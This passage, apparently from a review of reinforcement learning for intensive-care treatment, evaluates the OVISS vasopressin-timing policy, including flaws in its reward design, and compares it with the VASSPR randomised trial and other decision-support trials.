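| Estimation | Apply several estimators and compare simple policies | Gives the size of the possible improvement and its uncertainty |
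| Stress testing | Vary the reward, the patient groups and the assumptions about hidden factors | Shows whether the result depends on one choice |
| Prospective evaluation | Run silent tests, give advice, conduct controlled trials | Shows whether the system works in a hospital and helps patients |
| Lifecycle monitoring | Track treatments, overrides and outcomes after launch | Shows whether the benefit lasts |

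The higher rungs do not replace the lower ones. A perfectly randomised trial that measures only blood pressure can still miss kidney damage. Zhao also wants researchers to state the highest rung each study has reached, so that nobody mistakes a good simulation for clinical validation.

### Silent running

In a silent test, the system receives live data and stores its recommendations without showing them to clinicians. This reveals problems that do not show up in a finished dataset. For example, a policy may have learned from hourly averages, which a live system cannot calculate until the hour is over. Laboratory results may also arrive too late, or a hospital may record a drug order that nobody carried out.

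Researchers can also count how often the system recommends treatments with little support, and ask clinicians to review those cases afterwards. They may also find that the hospital's patients or practices have changed since the training data were collected.

In a silent test, patients still receive the treatments their clinicians chose, so the test cannot show how the recommended treatments would affect them. Estimating the policy's value from these data is still off-policy evaluation, with the same biases.

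### Advice that clinicians may override

Once clinicians see the recommendations, they may accept, modify, delay or ignore them. Zhao calls the result a joint human–AI policy. Let $\pi$ be the system's policy, $\pi_c$ the clinicians' own policy, and $p(s,a)$ the probability that they accept treatment $a$ in state $s$. If clinicians who refuse the advice do what they would have done anyway, patients receive treatment according to

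$$\pi_{\text{joint}}(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,p(s,a) + \pi_c(a \mid s)\left[1 - \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\,p(s,a')\right]$$

Offline evaluation usually estimates the value of $\pi$, assuming that clinicians accept every recommendation. Nobody can learn $p(s,a)$ from records made before the system existed.

When clinicians can accept or reject a system's advice, the resulting joint policy can be better or worse than the system's own. Suppose that, compared with usual care, the advice lowers mortality by four percentage points in half of all patients and raises it by two points in the other half. If clinicians always follow the advice, overall mortality falls by one point. If they accept 90% of the good advice and 10% of the bad, it falls by 1.7 points. If they accept 10% of the good advice and 90% of the bad, it rises by 0.7 points.

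Treatment in several steps adds another problem, because the value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ of a recommended dose assumes that all later treatment follows policy $\pi$. For example, a policy might withhold fluid now because it would start a vasopressor at the next step. If the doctor accepts the first recommendation but refuses the second, the patient gets neither treatment. If clinicians accept each recommendation independently 80% of the time, only about 2% of patients receive the policy's complete treatment over 18 steps.

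Clinicians may also trust the system too much (automation bias) or stop reading its messages because there are too many (alert fatigue). Zhao therefore recommends recording how the system presents its advice, how quickly clinicians respond and when they override it. The advice may also change what clinicians write in the records, which matters because those records may become training data for the next version.

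Testing a system's treatment advice without a comparison group can show whether clinicians use the system and whether obvious problems occur, but it cannot reliably show whether patients benefit. The patients or other parts of their care may change at the same time.

### Controlled trials and monitoring

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to care with or without the system, so the two groups should be similar even in ways that the records omit. With enough patients, a difference in survival is then good evidence of an effect. The trial measures the effect of the joint policy of clinicians and system, including ignored advice and delays, which is what a hospital needs to know before adopting the system.

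The result may not last, because staff, patients and standard treatments change. Zhao therefore recommends monitoring outcomes, overrides and data quality after launch, and conducting a review or returning to the old procedure if these change substantially. Successful advice can also make later evaluation harder. If nearly every doctor follows a recommendation to start a drug early, new records will soon contain few comparable patients who started late.

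### The OVISS rule for starting vasopressin

Research on septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, shows how large the gap can be between a good offline result and a trial. Doctors usually treat its low blood pressure with norepinephrine first. If that is not enough, guidelines suggest adding vasopressin, a hormone that narrows blood vessels by a different mechanism, but they do not establish the best time to start it.

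In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues tried to learn from patient records when to start vasopressin. They trained a policy on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals in a study known as OVISS. Every hour, for up to 120 hours, the policy determined whether to start vasopressin based on measurements such as blood pressure, lactate, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose. They then evaluated it on another 628 patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 others.

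The reward was handwritten. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal for intensive-care doctors, lists its terms:

- −20 points for death
- +1 for each hour of survival
- +3 for a fall in the SOFA score over the next six hours
- +1 for a fall in lactate over the next six hours
- +1 for raising a low mean arterial pressure to at least 65 mmHg within four hours
- +1 for a fall in the norepinephrine dose over the next four hours

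The Bottom Line points out that under these weights, counting only survival and death, a patient who moves to an ordinary ward after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies in intensive care after 44. With the study's hourly discount factor of 0.99, the patient who dies scores slightly more, about 22.8 points against 21.4. Rewarding improvements over several future hours can also count the same improvement repeatedly. If the SOFA score falls once and stays lower, up to six successive hours can each earn three points for it, for a total of 18, almost as much as the penalty for death.

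The norepinephrine term favours vasopressin directly. Adding vasopressin, which also raises blood pressure, usually allows doctors to reduce norepinephrine, and this earns a point whether or not the patient is better off. The original SOFA score counts norepinephrine but not vasopressin, so replacing norepinephrine with vasopressin can also improve that score.

The algorithm was fitted Q-iteration without pessimism. The Bottom Line criticises this because the policy could choose to start or withhold the drug in situations where clinicians had never done so. The learned rule used vasopressin far more often than clinicians did in the 227 external hospitals:

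| | Clinicians | OVISS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median SOFA score at the start | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate at the start (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The difference in timing is small compared with the difference in how many patients receive the drug. An advisory version would have recommended vasopressin for at least 5,698 of these patients who never received it, so clinicians would have had many recommendations to accept or refuse.

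### How strong the offline evidence was

Weighted importance sampling estimated the rule's value at 31 points of reward above that of the clinicians' treatment (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). However, among the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule also recommended it, the actual and recommended starting hours matched in only 338.

The main clinical result came from an agreement analysis, weighted and adjusted for the factors in the records. In the external hospitals, the odds of death were 19% lower where care agreed with the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91). Agreement was also associated with less than half the odds of needing a machine to replace kidney function.

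Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the difference in mortality. Their measure, the E-value, is

$$E = R + \sqrt{R(R-1)}$$

where $R$ is the risk ratio, turned round if necessary so that it is above 1. For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio, so $R$ is $\sqrt{1/0.81}$, or about 1.11, and $E$ is 1.46. A hidden factor associated with both agreement and survival by a risk ratio of 1.46 could therefore remove the apparent benefit. For the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect, 0.91, a factor of about 1.27 would be enough.

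That offers little protection in intensive care. If doctors give dying patients only comfort care and don't record the decision, treatment that departs from the rule can look dangerous.

The result also depended on the researchers' choices. With a discount factor of 0.95, the odds ratio was 0.91, and its interval included 1, which means no effect. The results were no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps or with equal weights for the parts of the reward. By Zhao's standard, this sensitivity to the reward means that the problem is not yet well specified.

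Agreement with a very different rule can also be associated with lower mortality. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) studied 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reached 0.25 µg/kg/min, and not before. Of the patients treated according to the protocol, 30.6% died, compared with 52.6% of the others, and the difference remained after adjustment for severity. But 63 of the 98 patients in the first group received no vasopressin because their norepinephrine dose stayed below the threshold, while 38 of the 57 in the second group reached the threshold and still received none. Grouping patients by adherence therefore produced groups that differed in severity, and the adjustment may not have fully corrected for this.

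### The randomised trial at Intermountain Health

While the OVISS researchers were analysing records, VASSPR, a trial of earlier vasopressin, was under way at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. The trial compared two fixed thresholds for adding vasopressin to other vasopressors: total doses equivalent to 0.1 and 0.4 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine.

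Each hospital started with a randomly chosen threshold and switched thresholds every month. Patients stayed with the threshold in use when they entered the trial, even if the hospital later switched. Each hospital therefore served as its own comparison, and the severity of a patient's illness could not influence which threshold applied.

The electronic ordering system offered a vasopressin order with the assigned threshold by default, and nurses started the drug when the dose of the other vasopressors reached that threshold. Doctors could choose another threshold or not use vasopressin. The researchers planned to analyse all patients in their assigned group whatever they received, so the trial measures what happens when a hospital adopts a threshold that its doctors may override. The ethics board waived individual consent, partly because both thresholds were within the range of usual care.

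The original plan was to enrol about 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in 28-day mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. According to Europa Press' *administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026), the trial eventually included 3,959 adults between February 2024 and July 2025. Earlier vasopressin did not improve survival or recovery, or shorten hospital stays. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood, was slightly more common with early treatment, but this did not significantly affect the outcomes that matter to patients.

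The results appeared in *JAMA*, which had also published OVISS. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026), a German news report from November, almost certainly describes the same trial, because it reports on a randomised *JAMA* study from Salt Lake City with the same finding.

### What the trial implies for the learned rule

VASSPR tested whether starting vasopressin at a lower fixed dose is better on average. It did not test the OVISS rule, and nobody in the trial received treatment based on the learned policy. The trial began enrolling patients more than a year before OVISS was published, and its protocol does not cite OVISS.

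The learned rule's median starting dose of 0.20 lies between the trial's two thresholds, but a quarter of its starts came at 0.08 or less and a quarter at 0.45 or more. It would therefore treat some patients earlier than the trial's early strategy and others later than its late one. If it correctly identified who benefits from early treatment, it could improve survival even though a low threshold for everyone does not.

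Some of the OVISS results fit this possibility. As a control, Kalimouttou and colleagues also tested a rule that starts vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock in every patient, and found no association with lower mortality. Three other simple rules, based on lactate, norepinephrine dose or blood pressure, were associated with higher mortality. These comparisons have the same weaknesses as the main result, but they show that OVISS never provided good evidence for starting vasopressin early in every patient.

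Still, the trial makes the benefit of the OVISS rule less plausible. The rule recommends vasopressin for 87% of patients, so it differs from usual care largely by giving the drug to many more of them. If giving it more readily does not help on average, nearly all of the rule's benefit would have to come from choosing the right hour for each patient. The records provide little direct evidence about that, because clinicians seldom started the drug in the hour the rule recommended.

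The trial also cannot rule out a small benefit from earlier treatment. Under its planning assumptions, 3,959 patients would give it an 80% chance of detecting a mortality difference of about four percentage points. Doctors who did not follow the assigned threshold would have made the two groups' treatment more similar, and patients who never needed 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine would have received the same treatment in either group.

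VASSPR does contradict the simple lesson that some readers drew from OVISS, that starting vasopressin earlier improves outcomes. Its randomised comparison did not find this. The headline of CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* states an effect that OVISS could not establish. In the article, the intensive-care doctor Natalie Achamallah says that OVISS does not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions, but that it does show that "outcomes are better when vasopressin is started earlier".

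The increase in cardiogenic shock, if real, is also a harm that the OVISS reward does not count separately. Vasopressin narrows the blood vessels, so the heart has to pump against more resistance. The damage would change the reward only if it affected survival or one of the other measurements.

A direct test would randomise patients to care with or without the rule's advice. A third group, treated using a fixed threshold that leads to about as much vasopressin use, would show whether the individual timing helps or only the amount of treatment matters. The software for such a trial is becoming available. According to FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*, a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic plans to randomise about 300 patients through decision support in their electronic records. The pilot too compares starting times based on the norepinephrine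 dose, so it does not test a learned policy.

### Trials of decision support and insulin dosing

Other trials in intensive care offer little direct evidence for learned treatment policies. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) reviewed ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients in total. Five tested AI and five tested other computerised decision support, so at most five involved reinforcement learning.

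Eight of the ten trials improved at least one measure of care, such as earlier recognition of deterioration or closer adherence to a protocol. Only two reported lower mortality. One tested a sepsis prediction model and the other an early-warning system, so neither is evidence that a learned policy chooses better treatments. A warning can help by bringing a doctor to the bedside sooner, even if the system has no information about which dose to give.

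Munoz and colleagues also found that the trials often did not fully report how clinicians interacted with the AI. Without this information, readers cannot tell whether a system failed because its advice was poor or because clinicians did not follow it.

Insulin dosing is easier to test prospectively because a sensor shows the effect on glucose within hours, and researchers can adjust the next dose accordingly. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite a system by Jafar, Pasqua and colleagues that uses reinforcement learning to advise people with diabetes who inject insulin several times a day. Its developers reported both simulated and clinical results in 2024. To show that such advice improves on ordinary dosing, a trial needs a comparison group and has to measure episodes of low glucose as well as the average level. Kalimouttou and colleagues also cite the REINFORCE trial, which used reinforcement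 learning to personalise messages about taking medication, a much less risky decision than choosing a dose.

Rewards for insulin policies are usually handwritten functions of glucose, like the risk index in the simulator experiments. A successful trial of such a policy would support the optimiser and the choice of reward, but not show that a reward learned from clinical notes or clinicians' judgements leads to better treatment. CN-PR, the reward that Tan and colleagues fitted to graded discharge summaries, has so far been evaluated only on recorded patients. Testing its contribution would require a trial comparing a policy trained with it to one trained in the same way with a handwritten reward.
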